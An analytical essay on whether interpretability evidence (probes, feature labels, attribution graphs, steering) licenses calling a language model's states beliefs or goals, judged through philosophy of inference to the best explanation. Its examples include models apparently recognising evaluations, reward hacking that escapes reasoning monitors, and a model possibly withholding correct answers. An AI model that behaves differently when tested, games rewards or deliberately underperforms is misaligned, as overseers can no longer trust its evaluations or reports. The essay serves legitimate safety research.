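# Whether interpretability findings justify attributing beliefs or goals to AI models

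## What interpretability research observes inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) explains that developers design the training process but the network learns its own inner workings, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out how it does something. They increasingly describe their findings in terms of mental states, saying that the model plans, knows, suspects or wants something. An attribution is a claim that a system has such a state.

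Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attribute a belief to Claude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which reports cases where "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". They picked 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) at random from the model's responses in a transcript and recorded the numbers inside the network at each one. A second network, trained to do so, turned each set of numbers into a short English text. An automated grader then checked each text for signs that the model thought it was being tested, and flagged the transcript if at least one text showed them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, signs of awareness appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of the problems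 in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary user conversations.

Those percentages describe texts generated from numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer the belief from them, and they call the model's true belief unobservable. The interpretability company Goodfire made a similar leap in the title of *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a good score through a shortcut that the task's designers did not want. Goodfire found a direction in a space of numbers, and judging how well that finding supports the word "know" requires some understanding of how models work internally.

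### From text to a next word

To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model's software first splits it into tokens, here mostly whole words, and looks up a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each one. The list for "Dallas" starts out the same in every sentence.

The lists then go through a stack of layers, usually dozens. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a component called a multi-layer perceptron processes the information within each position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Both add their results to the list already at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input are called activations. By the later layers, the list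 at the final word "is" can contain information that attention has brought from "capital", "state" and "Dallas".

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's list of numbers into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, "Austin" has the highest probability. The software adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

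Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model answers "Austin". Neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas. The model may have identified Texas as an intermediate step, or it may have only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The output is the same in both cases, so researchers look inside the model to find out which happened.

### Methods that only observe

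A researcher who suspects that a model represents Texas internally can train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from another model's activations. The researcher collects sentences that involve Texas without naming it and others that involve different states, records the activations for both, and finds a direction that separates the two groups.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for the property of being under evaluation. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One member of each pair was of the type "You are talking to a real user:" and the other of the type "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer $\ell$ they took the activation $a_\ell$ at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version, and averaged:

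$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right)$$

The probe is $v_\ell$ scaled to length one. Its only raw output is the projection of a new prompt's activation onto this vector, a single number that is lower for prompts that look more like an evaluation.

In six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, a probe distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. (AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen pair, one prompt of each kind, in the right order; chance is 0.5.) At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below chance. The test conversations came from a collection of user chats and the evaluation prompts from an honesty benchmark, and these differ in many ways besides whether anyone is testing the model. The scores may therefore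 partly reflect style, even though the probe's direction came from pairs built around the user/evaluator contrast and random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way. This is a general weakness of probes, which according to Sharkey and colleagues detect correlations rather than causal variables.

A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. The alternative is to start from the network and see what it contains. Early attempts looked at single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

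$$a \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d$ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, called a feature, and almost all of the strengths $f$ are zero for any given activation. For the word "Dallas", the raw result is a short list of feature numbers and strengths, with no words attached. Somebody adds the label "Texas" later, after examining the passages in which a feature is most active and guessing what they have in common. Because a dictionary can have millions of features, another language model now often does the labeling, as in the pipeline that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents.

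The label is therefore an interpretation, which the word "feature" tends to hide. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use the word for both a direction inside the network and the property in the world that the direction is supposed to represent. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. An autoencoder finds vehicles, and the claim that one of them represents Texas is a hypothesis about its content.

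Circuit tracing estimates how features affect each other. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one computation. The method in *Circuit Tracing* swaps parts of the model for a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then traces the computation through this replacement on one prompt. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram of features with arrows showing the estimated influence of each on later features and on the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph for the Dallas sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. Because the arrows estimate causal influence within the replacement, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by disturbing the original model.

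### Methods that intervene

An intervention is a change to a model's activations or components, made to see what effect it has downstream. In ablation, the crudest kind, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value, then lets the rest of the network run. If the Texas features matter to the answer, ablating them should lower the score for "Austin".

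In activation patching, researchers run the model on "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" and save its activations. They then run it on the same sentence with Dallas in place of Oakland, but overwrite the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that activation carried whatever distinguishes the two sentences. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with features. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a feature's label, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model relies only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

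Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, at a strength the researcher chooses. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards the evaluation end of the probe's direction and had another model rate, from 0 to 3, how much each response showed awareness of a test. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points from near zero, so the direction can cause models to talk about testing. Without steering, however, a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the response would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, close to the results for random directions.

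These two results are compatible, and together they show a limit of steering. Steering strongly along a direction shows how the network behaves under that intervention, which may put it in a state it never enters on its own. At some strengths, one of the models returned empty responses. Ablation is a closer test of what the direction contributes during normal operation, though it can also put the network in an unusual state.

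### Representing, believing, having a goal

If the interventions on the Dallas sentence all have the predicted effects, it is fair to say that the model represents Texas, meaning that an internal state carries information about Texas and the model uses that state to stand for Texas.

Saying that a model believes Dallas is in Texas is a stronger claim than saying that it represents Texas. A system that believes something takes it to be true and acts accordingly. Texas is a topic, which can't be true or false, and a model can represent even a complete claim without accepting it, as it presumably must when it processes a novel or a list of common errors. Saying that the model has the goal of answering correctly is a stronger claim still. A system with a goal directs its actions towards an outcome and changes its means when circumstances change, which a single answer to a single prompt cannot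 show. Philosophers disagree about exactly what beliefs and goals require, but most accounts require more than representing a topic.

As a control, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measurement to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in real work. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The activations carried information about evaluation because evaluation was the subject, which gives no support to the claim that the model believed it was being evaluated. The two transcripts also provide no evidence about the model's goals, since a model that did believe it was being tested might try to pass, try to hide something, or do exactly what it would have done anyway.

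Goodfire's use of the word "know" has the same difficulty. To show that its direction stands for a real concept, Goodfire looked up the internet passages that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another describes a machine-learning agent that hid information in an image. These passages are good evidence that the direction relates to gaming a measure. But the model is only reading about cheating by others, so activity along the direction does not by itself show that the model represents itself as cheating. Goodfire's probes also detect reward hacking in models' own work, including instances that monitors reading the models' written reasoning miss. This is better evidence, but a model might still represent cheating simply because the task has an obvious loophole.

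The difference matters because deception is usually defined by belief (the deceiver tries to make others accept what it believes is false) and scheming by goals (the schemer pursues a goal while hiding it). Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of real misbehaviour by AI systems often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A finding about representation alone is not enough to determine whether the model was deceiving or scheming.

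### The order of judgement

Attributing a belief or goal to a model is easiest to judge in a fixed order: stating the claim, establishing the evidence, comparing rival explanations, and checking whether the evidence can distinguish between them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a small experiment, described as preliminary, that can illustrate these steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

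The claim that the model knows the right answer and withholds it needs correcting, because it attributes to the model both a belief (that option B is correct, for example) and a goal (that the user should not get the answer).

The evidence is that accuracy fell and that researchers found harm-detecting features interacting with a refusal feature, which reduces the model's attention to the correct option. Steering against that single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

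At least three explanations are possible. The model may be withholding the answer on purpose. The harmful framing may lead it to mistake the wrong answer for the right one. Or the refusal signal may block its access to the correct option, so that its answer is more or less a guess. Choosing the explanation that would best account for the evidence is called inference to the best explanation, and most attributions of beliefs or goals to AI models rely on it.

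The recovery to 93% does little to separate the three explanations, since the refusal feature could be part of the causal chain in any of them. The reduced attention fits the third most directly. The 48.1% accuracy on two-option questions is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that knew every answer and was trying to withhold it could choose the other option each time and score close to zero. But a model that reliably reversed its answer on half the questions and answered the rest honestly would also score about 50%. Swapping the order of the options would help tell these cases apart. A model that has lost access to the correct option and falls back on a default letter should keep choosing that letter, whereas a model that is avoiding the correct answer should follow the wrong one to its new position. Following the wrong answer would still not distinguish withholding from a mistaken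 belief, since a model that took the wrong answer for the right one would do the same.

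## When the best explanation deserves to be believed

Suppose researchers swapped the options and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept choosing the same letter. Blocked access to the correct option would then explain its wrong answers better than deliberate withholding or a mistaken belief would. But philosophers of science have long disagreed about when we should believe an explanation because it is the best one, a form of reasoning called inference to the best explanation (IBE).

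The most influential account, Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000), gives the example of an astronomer who finds that a star's light has shifted towards the red end of the spectrum and infers that the star is moving away from the earth. Nobody sees the star move, but the astronomer accepts that it does because its motion would explain the red shift. This reasoning is circular, since the motion explains the red shift and the red shift is the reason for believing in the motion, but Lipton considers the circularity harmless and common in science. By the same reasoning, researchers may cite a model's activations as evidence for a belief and the belief as the explanation of the activations.

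Simpler rules of inference cannot replace inference to the best explanation (IBE). Extrapolation can take us from the black ravens we have seen to all ravens, but never from a red shift to a motion, or from a list of numbers to a belief. Testing predictions can support hypotheses about things we have not observed, but it also counts irrelevant observations as evidence. For example, "all ravens are black" implies "either all ravens are black or the sun will rise tomorrow", which a sunrise tomorrow would make true. If every successful prediction supported the hypothesis that implies it, that sunrise would be evidence that all ravens are black. IBE excludes this because the colour of ravens would not explain the sunrise.

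### Likely explanations and lovely ones

The name of the rule is slightly misleading, because it implies that scientists draw exactly one conclusion from any set of data. In practice, they sometimes accept none of the candidate explanations and sometimes accept several compatible ones. Lipton therefore revises the rule to say that we should infer the best of the available competing explanations, provided that it is good enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), philosophers still lack a criterion for what counts as good enough (abduction is another name for IBE).

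Explaining Haiku's wrong answers by its refusal feature can be compatible with explaining them by its beliefs and goals, since a model that withholds answers must do so by some mechanism. Finding the mechanism therefore doesn't refute the attribution of beliefs and goals, but it doesn't support it either if the same mechanism could operate in a model with no goal.

"Best" is ambiguous too. It could mean the explanation most likely to be true, which Lipton calls the likeliest, or the one that would give the most understanding if it were true, which he calls the loveliest. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is likely but not lovely, since it is almost certainly true but provides almost no understanding.

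Lipton took the best explanation to be the loveliest one, and proposed that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. That is, they judge an explanation probable because of how much it would help them understand. Scientists do infer whatever they judge likeliest, but saying only this doesn't explain how they judge likeliness, just as saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals doesn't explain how they cook them.

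Explanations of language models can merely restate the behavior they are meant to explain, like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive power". "The model answers wrongly after harmful statements because it has a tendency to do so" is safe but useless. "The model wants to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it" would explain far more, including the wrong answers, the outright refusals and perhaps some evasive replies elsewhere. That makes it a much lovelier explanation, and the dispute over inference to the best explanation is largely about whether such appeal is evidence that an explanation is true.

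### Describing an inference and justifying it

Lipton separates two problems. One is to describe the principles people follow when they weigh evidence. The other is to justify those principles, for example by showing that they tend to lead to true conclusions.

Even the descriptive claim needs defending. Its defenders must identify what makes an explanation lovely and show that lovely explanations match the ones scientists judge likely. Lipton suggests scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity, but some of these are hard to analyze. For example, an explanation may seem simple in one formulation and complex in another. Lipton thinks the match generally holds, because hypotheses that explain a lot and do so precisely tend to be better supported. The empty explanation of opium's effects is no counterexample, because it doesn't compete with a deeper one about molecules and nerves,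 and a scientist can accept both.

It is harder to show that loveliness guides the judgement rather than merely accompanying it. A critic can grant the match but attribute the judgement to something else. Precise predictions, for instance, may lend more support because they were less probable beforehand. Lipton answers that the rival accounts of inference fail in too many cases, and that the match would be a strange coincidence if scientists were not selecting hypotheses for their explanatory merits.

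Psychologists have tested something close to this for beliefs. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, showed 41 people animations of a player searching boxes for keys that open the way to a treasure. After each animation, the participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to give each one as a description. The researchers then compared the rankings with three measures. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done. Informativity was how much it would tell a listener who could see the scene but had drawn no conclusions from the player's actions. Causal relevance combined two quantities, which for a belief $B$ are roughly

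$$\text{necessity} = P(\text{different actions} \mid do(B \text{ false}))$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{same actions} \mid do(B \text{ true}))$$

where $do$ means reaching into a simulated player's mind and setting the belief by hand. The score gave necessity more weight for unusual beliefs and sufficiency more weight for usual ones.

Causal relevance correlated with the average human ranking at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for accuracy, 0.43 for informativity and 0.68 for those two together. Adding accuracy to causal relevance raised the correlation only to 0.82. To illustrate Lipton's distinction, when the player walks to box 1, "the player thinks that there is a blue key in box 1" seems a good explanation, but "the player believes that box 2 is empty" seems a poor one, even when it is almost certainly true.

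The design favoured the result to some extent. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, so accuracy could make little difference, and asked participants which ones felt most natural to say rather than which ones they would bet on. Everyone also assumed that the player had beliefs. The experiment is good evidence about which beliefs people mention once they assume there is a mind to describe, but that assumption is in dispute for language models.

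Other experiments suggest that the habit can lead to errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated the chance that it would happen. In another study it cites, by Tania Lombrozo, people greatly overestimated the probability of simple explanations. But it also cites experiments in which participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations were more accurate.

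Lipton acknowledges that IBE does little to solve the problem of justification. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can show induction to be reliable. A deductive argument cannot do it, because past observations never guarantee anything about the future, and an inductive argument would be circular. This problem applies to IBE as much as to any other form of induction. IBE may even seem harder to justify, since it is unclear why the most illuminating hypothesis should also be the true one, though Lipton suspects that the success of any other method would be just as mysterious.

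Philosophers have also used IBE more modestly, to defend scientific realism, the view that there is good reason to think well-supported theories are at least roughly true, including what they imply about things nobody can observe. Hilary Putnam argued that if a theory's many predictions all come true, the best explanation is that the theory is true, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. Lipton sees considerable force in the objection that this argument uses IBE to vindicate IBE. Also, other theories, incompatible with the first, would have made the same successful predictions, and their truth would explain the success equally well. Arguing that an attribution must be true because it predicts a model's behaviour so well is Putnam's argument on a smaller scale, and it has the same weaknesses.

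Researchers use inference to the best explanation (IBE) to attribute beliefs to models, but that does not show that the attributions are justified. Anthropic's researchers write that Claude believed it was being evaluated, and Goodfire's write that models know when they are reward hacking. Both groups may be reasoning as people ordinarily do about one another, and their inferences may still be bad.

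Lipton does see a use for IBE in justifying more specific practices, such as giving more weight to data that a hypothesis correctly predicted than to data that scientists built it to fit. By that standard, an attribution that somebody made to explain a transcript they had already read has less support than one that correctly predicted the effect of a new intervention.

### Why this rather than that

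Many requests for an explanation are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. What counts as a good answer depends on the alternative, which Lipton calls the foil. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Untreated syphilis can explain why Smith developed paresis, a form of partial paralysis, when Jones, who never had syphilis, did not, but not why Smith did when Doe, who also had untreated syphilis, did not. Roughly, a good explanation cites a cause that was present in one case and absent in the other.

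Lipton's main illustration is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. Almost all the women who caught the fever were in one of the hospital's two maternity wards. Semmelweis asked why the disease struck there rather than in the other ward, and so ruled out every hypothesis that applied equally to both, such as an epidemic influence over the whole district. Medical students examined women only in the ward with more cases, and they came straight from performing autopsies. Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands, and the fever declined. The hypothesis that the students carried infection from the autopsies now explained both the difference between the wards and the decline within one of them.

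A controlled intervention on a model has the same form. Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's answer about Dallas from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by replacing some of its features. The prompt and the model's weights stayed the same, so the replaced features or the downstream effects of replacing them must explain the difference. Semmelweis took care to change nothing else in the clinic while the hand-washing was under way. The equivalent precaution in a network is to make a change of the same size in a random direction, to check whether an arbitrary disturbance would also have altered the answer.

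Considering the foil also shows the limits of such an experiment. Steering against Haiku's refusal feature explains why the model did better with steering than without it. It does not explain why the model would be withholding answers rather than losing access to them, because the same cause may be present in both cases. Similarly, syphilis does not explain why Smith developed paresis and Doe did not if both had syphilis.

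Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that explanation plays any part in the Semmelweis case. Semmelweis compared two situations that differed in one respect and concluded that this respect was the cause, which is John Stuart Mill's "method of difference". The inference can be described in terms of explanation but does not depend on it. In Norton's view, the same is true of most supposed cases of inference to the best explanation. Scientists prefer one hypothesis because the evidence contradicts its rivals, or because the rivals carry an "evidential debt", meaning that they require further assumptions that no evidence supports. Then, often without saying so, scientists move from "better than the others" to "true", a step Norton considers fragile.

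This account fits interpretability fairly well, whether or not it is right about Semmelweis. The method of difference can establish that a feature affects an answer, but not that the feature is part of a belief or a goal. For that further claim, the researcher relies on the appeal of the explanation. The withholding hypothesis also carries the kind of debt Norton describes, because it assumes two things for which the steering result is not evidence: that Haiku retains the correct answer while giving the wrong one, and that it does so for the sake of some outcome.

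### Whether loveliness is a guide to truth

Lipton named one standard objection after Hungerford, the novelist associated with the saying that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. According to this objection, if the loveliness of an explanation varies from person to person, it is too subjective to guide anyone to the truth. Walker (2008), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, sets out Lipton's reply. Good inference also varies with the audience, because people have different evidence and background beliefs, and an account of inference ought to reflect this. Differing interests need not produce conflict either, since two people who contrast the same event with different alternatives may cite different causes, both of them real.

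Walker finds the reply incomplete because it shows that some variation is normal, but not that people are right to rely on something so variable. Walker's own answer draws on Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists learn their trade from exemplars, which are solved problems that the whole community accepts and uses as patterns for new solutions. Exemplars provide a shared standard for good explanations, and if they are close to the truth, explanations that resemble them are more likely to be true. An engineer and a psychologist who look at the same attribution graph may well disagree about which explanation is the lovely one. To settle the matter in Walker's way, they would need agreed cases of models whose beliefs are known. Such cases are hard to find if, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, a model's true belief is unobservable.

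Voltaire's objection, that IBE assumes we live in the loveliest of all possible worlds, is more serious. It is named after Voltaire because his *Candide* mocked the doctrine that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Lipton answers that this is Hume's problem again, which troubles every kind of induction equally. Walker replies, fairly, that someone who accepts induction can still want a reason to trust loveliness in particular.

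The obvious reason to believe the best explanation would be that such explanations have a good track record. Cabrera's overview of the debate, *Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes this defence and its problems. We can't test it by counting the lovely theories among the true ones, because people partly use explanatory virtues to decide which theories are true. We can count theories that went on to predict successfully, but the record is mixed. Newtonian mechanics was about as lovely as theories get, and physicists have replaced it. Elliott Sober adds that people remember the beautiful theories that succeeded and forget those that failed. Cabrera knows of no study that has counted both.

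It may be more productive to consider the virtues separately. Fitting background knowledge and needing fewer unsupported assumptions each make a hypothesis more probable, almost by definition. But scope, precision and mechanism add content, and Cabrera argues that added content makes a hypothesis less probable because more of it could be false.

Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation (IBE), makes the general objection that explanatory merit cannot be a sign of truth, because better explanations are more informative and more informative claims are less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the more informative theory is obviously less likely to be true only when one theory is an extension of the other. Special relativity and Lorentz's rival ether theory, for example, make the same predictions, and it is unclear in what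 sense relativity has more ways of being false.

This defence works well for physics but poorly for many attributions to AI models, because they often extend a simpler claim. For example, "the model represents the user's harmful intent and wants to frustrate it" adds a desire to "the model represents the user's harmful intent". Whatever the evidence, the longer claim cannot be more probable than the shorter one. It may still be true, but showing this requires evidence for the added part, and being a more satisfying explanation does not count as such evidence.

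### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's most famous objection is that IBE selects the best of the explanations anyone has thought of, which may all be false. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts one of van Fraassen's examples. You hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. You don't think of a mouse, and consider only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these.

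Attributions to AI models can go wrong in this way. Someone who considered only deliberate withholding and mistaken belief as explanations for Haiku's wrong answers would be choosing between two claims about the model's mind. They might reasonably choose withholding without ever considering blocked access.

Lipton offered two replies. One is that comparing a hypothesis with its own negation always gives us a complete list. Dellsén points out that a negation usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, "there was a break-in" explains what you see, while "there was no break-in" does not. Any hypothesis that explained the evidence at all would therefore win such a comparison.

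Lipton's other, more ingenious reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have. Lipton argues that they could do this only if their background theories were roughly true. Those theories were once candidates themselves, so scientists must be fairly good at including true theories among the candidates they consider. Dellsén finds an ambiguity in "reliably rank". If it means ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them, scientists can do it even with false background theories, since evidence can mislead. Geologists, for example, had good evidence until the 1950s or 1960s that the continents were fixed. If it means ranking theories by how close they are to the truth, nobody should grant that scientists can do it, because they have no access to the truth except through the evidence.

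Jonah Schupbach, whose argument Dellsén also examines, thinks it is wrong to fault IBE for the poor hypotheses it is given, since any form of inference, including valid deduction, will produce bad conclusions from bad material. But in the mouse case the premises are true, because the noises are real and the prank is the best of the three explanations. The conclusion is still improbable, which a good form of inference is supposed to prevent. If Schupbach means that we should judge IBE only on lists that contain a true hypothesis, Dellsén replies that this no longer addresses the objection, which is about lists that do not contain one.

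Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, revises the rule instead. In Davey's version, if a person is justified in believing that a hypothesis is the best of all the easily available explanations, they are justified in believing the hypothesis. The easily available explanations include those the person has already thought of, would think of after a little calm reflection, or could learn from a textbook or a nearby expert. Scientists who have spent years collecting and testing rival explanations may meet this condition, but someone who finds a mess in the kitchen and angrily blames one flatmate without considering the other does not.

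In the remaining cases, people have looked carefully but still seem unjustified in drawing the conclusion. Davey imagines many searches for Bigfoot in a forest that nobody knows well. They find nothing, and the best available explanation is that there is no Bigfoot. But the forest has kept producing surprises, so it would be rash to be sure. Davey argues that the searchers are not yet justified even in believing that this explanation is the best one available. For that, they would need some reason to expect it to remain the best as more evidence comes in.

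This saves the rule by making its premise much harder to establish. A researcher can no longer believe an explanation just because it is the best of the candidates. The researcher must also know the subject well enough to expect no surprises, and the inside of a language model is still much like Davey's forest. Someone who had inferred from Heidari and colleagues' steering result alone that the models' awareness of testing had been located would have been surprised when the unsteered models' probe scores predicted so little.

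The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more cautious version of IBE, in which one concludes only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than the rivals considered. The bad lot objection does not apply to this version, because it does not assume that any of the hypotheses considered is true. On this basis, researchers could report that withholding explains these answers better than a mistaken belief does, but not that the model is withholding.

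### Explanation and probability

William Roche and Sober make their objection in a 2013 paper whose title begins "Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant". They argue that once the evidence has been taken into account, the further fact that a hypothesis would explain it does not change the hypothesis's probability. If they are right, a researcher who has already worked out how probable the data would be with and without a hidden goal gains no further evidence for the goal by noting how well it would explain the data. Several philosophers have published replies, including Kevin McCain and Ted Poston, Marc Lange, and Cabrera.

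The usual framework for this dispute is Bayesianism, which treats rational belief as a matter of degrees that follow the rules of probability. For two hypotheses and some evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares the priors, the probabilities of the hypotheses before the evidence comes in. The second compares the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. The formula has no term for how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. Van Fraassen argued that one shouldn't be added, because anyone who gave lovely hypotheses extra probability after doing the calculation would be willing to accept a series of bets that together guaranteed a loss.

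Lipton's compromise was to use explanation earlier, when estimating the probabilities that go into Bayes's theorem, since people often have no figures for them. Simplicity and unification can help to set the priors, and thinking about how a hypothesis would explain the evidence can help to estimate the likelihoods. Explanation may therefore still be useful even if Roche and Sober are right that it is redundant once all the probabilities are in place.

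Haiku's accuracy of 48.1% on 129 questions, for example, is 62 correct answers. If the model was guessing with even odds, the chance of exactly 62 is about 6.4%. Suppose instead that it was withholding the answer on some questions, and that nothing indicates how many, so that every score from 0 to 129 is equally likely. The chance of 62 is then 1 in 130, or about 0.8%. The evidence therefore favours guessing by a factor of about eight. Guessing has this advantage because it is the more precise hypothesis, so one of the virtues on Lipton's list can be expressed here as a likelihood.

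The priors are more troublesome. Someone who initially thought withholding ten times as plausible as guessing would still slightly favour withholding after seeing the score. Experience of people might suggest such a prior, because a person who learns that a questioner means harm and then gives a wrong answer has probably done so on purpose. It is much less clear that such experience is the right guide to a language model.

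The compromise gives no way to resolve this. On the mainstream Bayesian view, any coherent set of priors is as good as any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary neighbour who, for no reason at all, gives the best explanations even higher priors than an admirer of IBE does. It is hard to say what this neighbour should do differently on Lipton's advice. Jonathan Weisberg has proposed that explanatory considerations help to single out one correct set of priors, but admits that the proposal is far from complete. A stricter Bayesian may say that people should not assign probabilities to the hypotheses at all when nobody can estimate the priors with any objectivity and there won't be enough further evidence to outweigh them.

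### What a defender of an attribution has to show

Someone who defends a belief or goal attribution as the best explanation must therefore supply three things, the most straightforward of which is a list of rival explanations. The list should include explanations that do not involve the model's mind. A signal of evaluation awareness might instead reflect the topic or style of the text, and a steering result might occur because the intervention put the network in an abnormal state. Davey's standard also requires asking other people for rival explanations, preferably including some who expect the attribution to be wrong.

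The defender also needs a threshold for "good enough". Philosophy has not provided one, so researchers have to choose it themselves, and they should do so before they see the results. They need to specify how well the explanation must account for the evidence and how much better it must be than its nearest rival. The right threshold depends on the use. A modest lead is enough to justify reading a transcript by hand or running another experiment, but a public statement that a model was scheming needs much stronger support.

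The last requirement is a reason to think that explanatory virtues track the truth about AI models. People have long explained one another by beliefs and goals, with considerable success, but that record covers only people. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they may produce many of the outward signs of belief even if nothing inside them functions as a belief. A relevant record would list earlier attributions to models, the predictions researchers drew from each about new interventions, and the results. To avoid the bias that Sober describes, it would have to include attributions that researchers proposed and later dropped.

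## What a model must have to count as believing or wanting something

People who agree about what researchers have found inside a model can still disagree about whether it believes anything, because they mean different things by "believes". Most philosophical accounts belong to one of two families. Representationalists hold that having a belief or a goal requires an internal state with the right content and role. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and goals best predict its behaviour, assuming it is rational, regardless of how it works inside. If researchers find a direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones, a representationalist has a candidate for a belief, but an interpretationist has learned nothing directly relevant. The evidence needed for Anthropic's claim that Claude believed it was being evaluated therefore depends on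 which kind of belief Anthropic means.

### An internal state that works as a belief

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that interpretability researchers need to find a system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a model that represents "don't kill humans", so these features alone don't show which proposition it represents. A model that represents the proposition that a war has started might believe it or want it to be true.

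Chalmers's long-term aim is to produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes, though no current method comes close to doing so. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. They look for a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to write. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on it. To find out whether a person thinks one event is more likely than another, you can offer her a dollar if the first happens or a dollar if the second does, and see which she chooses. A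 language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain.

The first of the four conditions is accuracy, which means that the state should mostly mark true sentences as true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. People attribute beliefs to a model largely to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts in the same way, by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model that learned from misleading text might reasonably believe falsehoods, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test. An accurate state might still be tracking something other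 than truth, such as whether a sentence is easy to verify online or whether most Westerners believe it, because the true sentences on any list of well-settled facts also have those properties. Some probes that seemed to detect truth failed once researchers added sentences containing "not".

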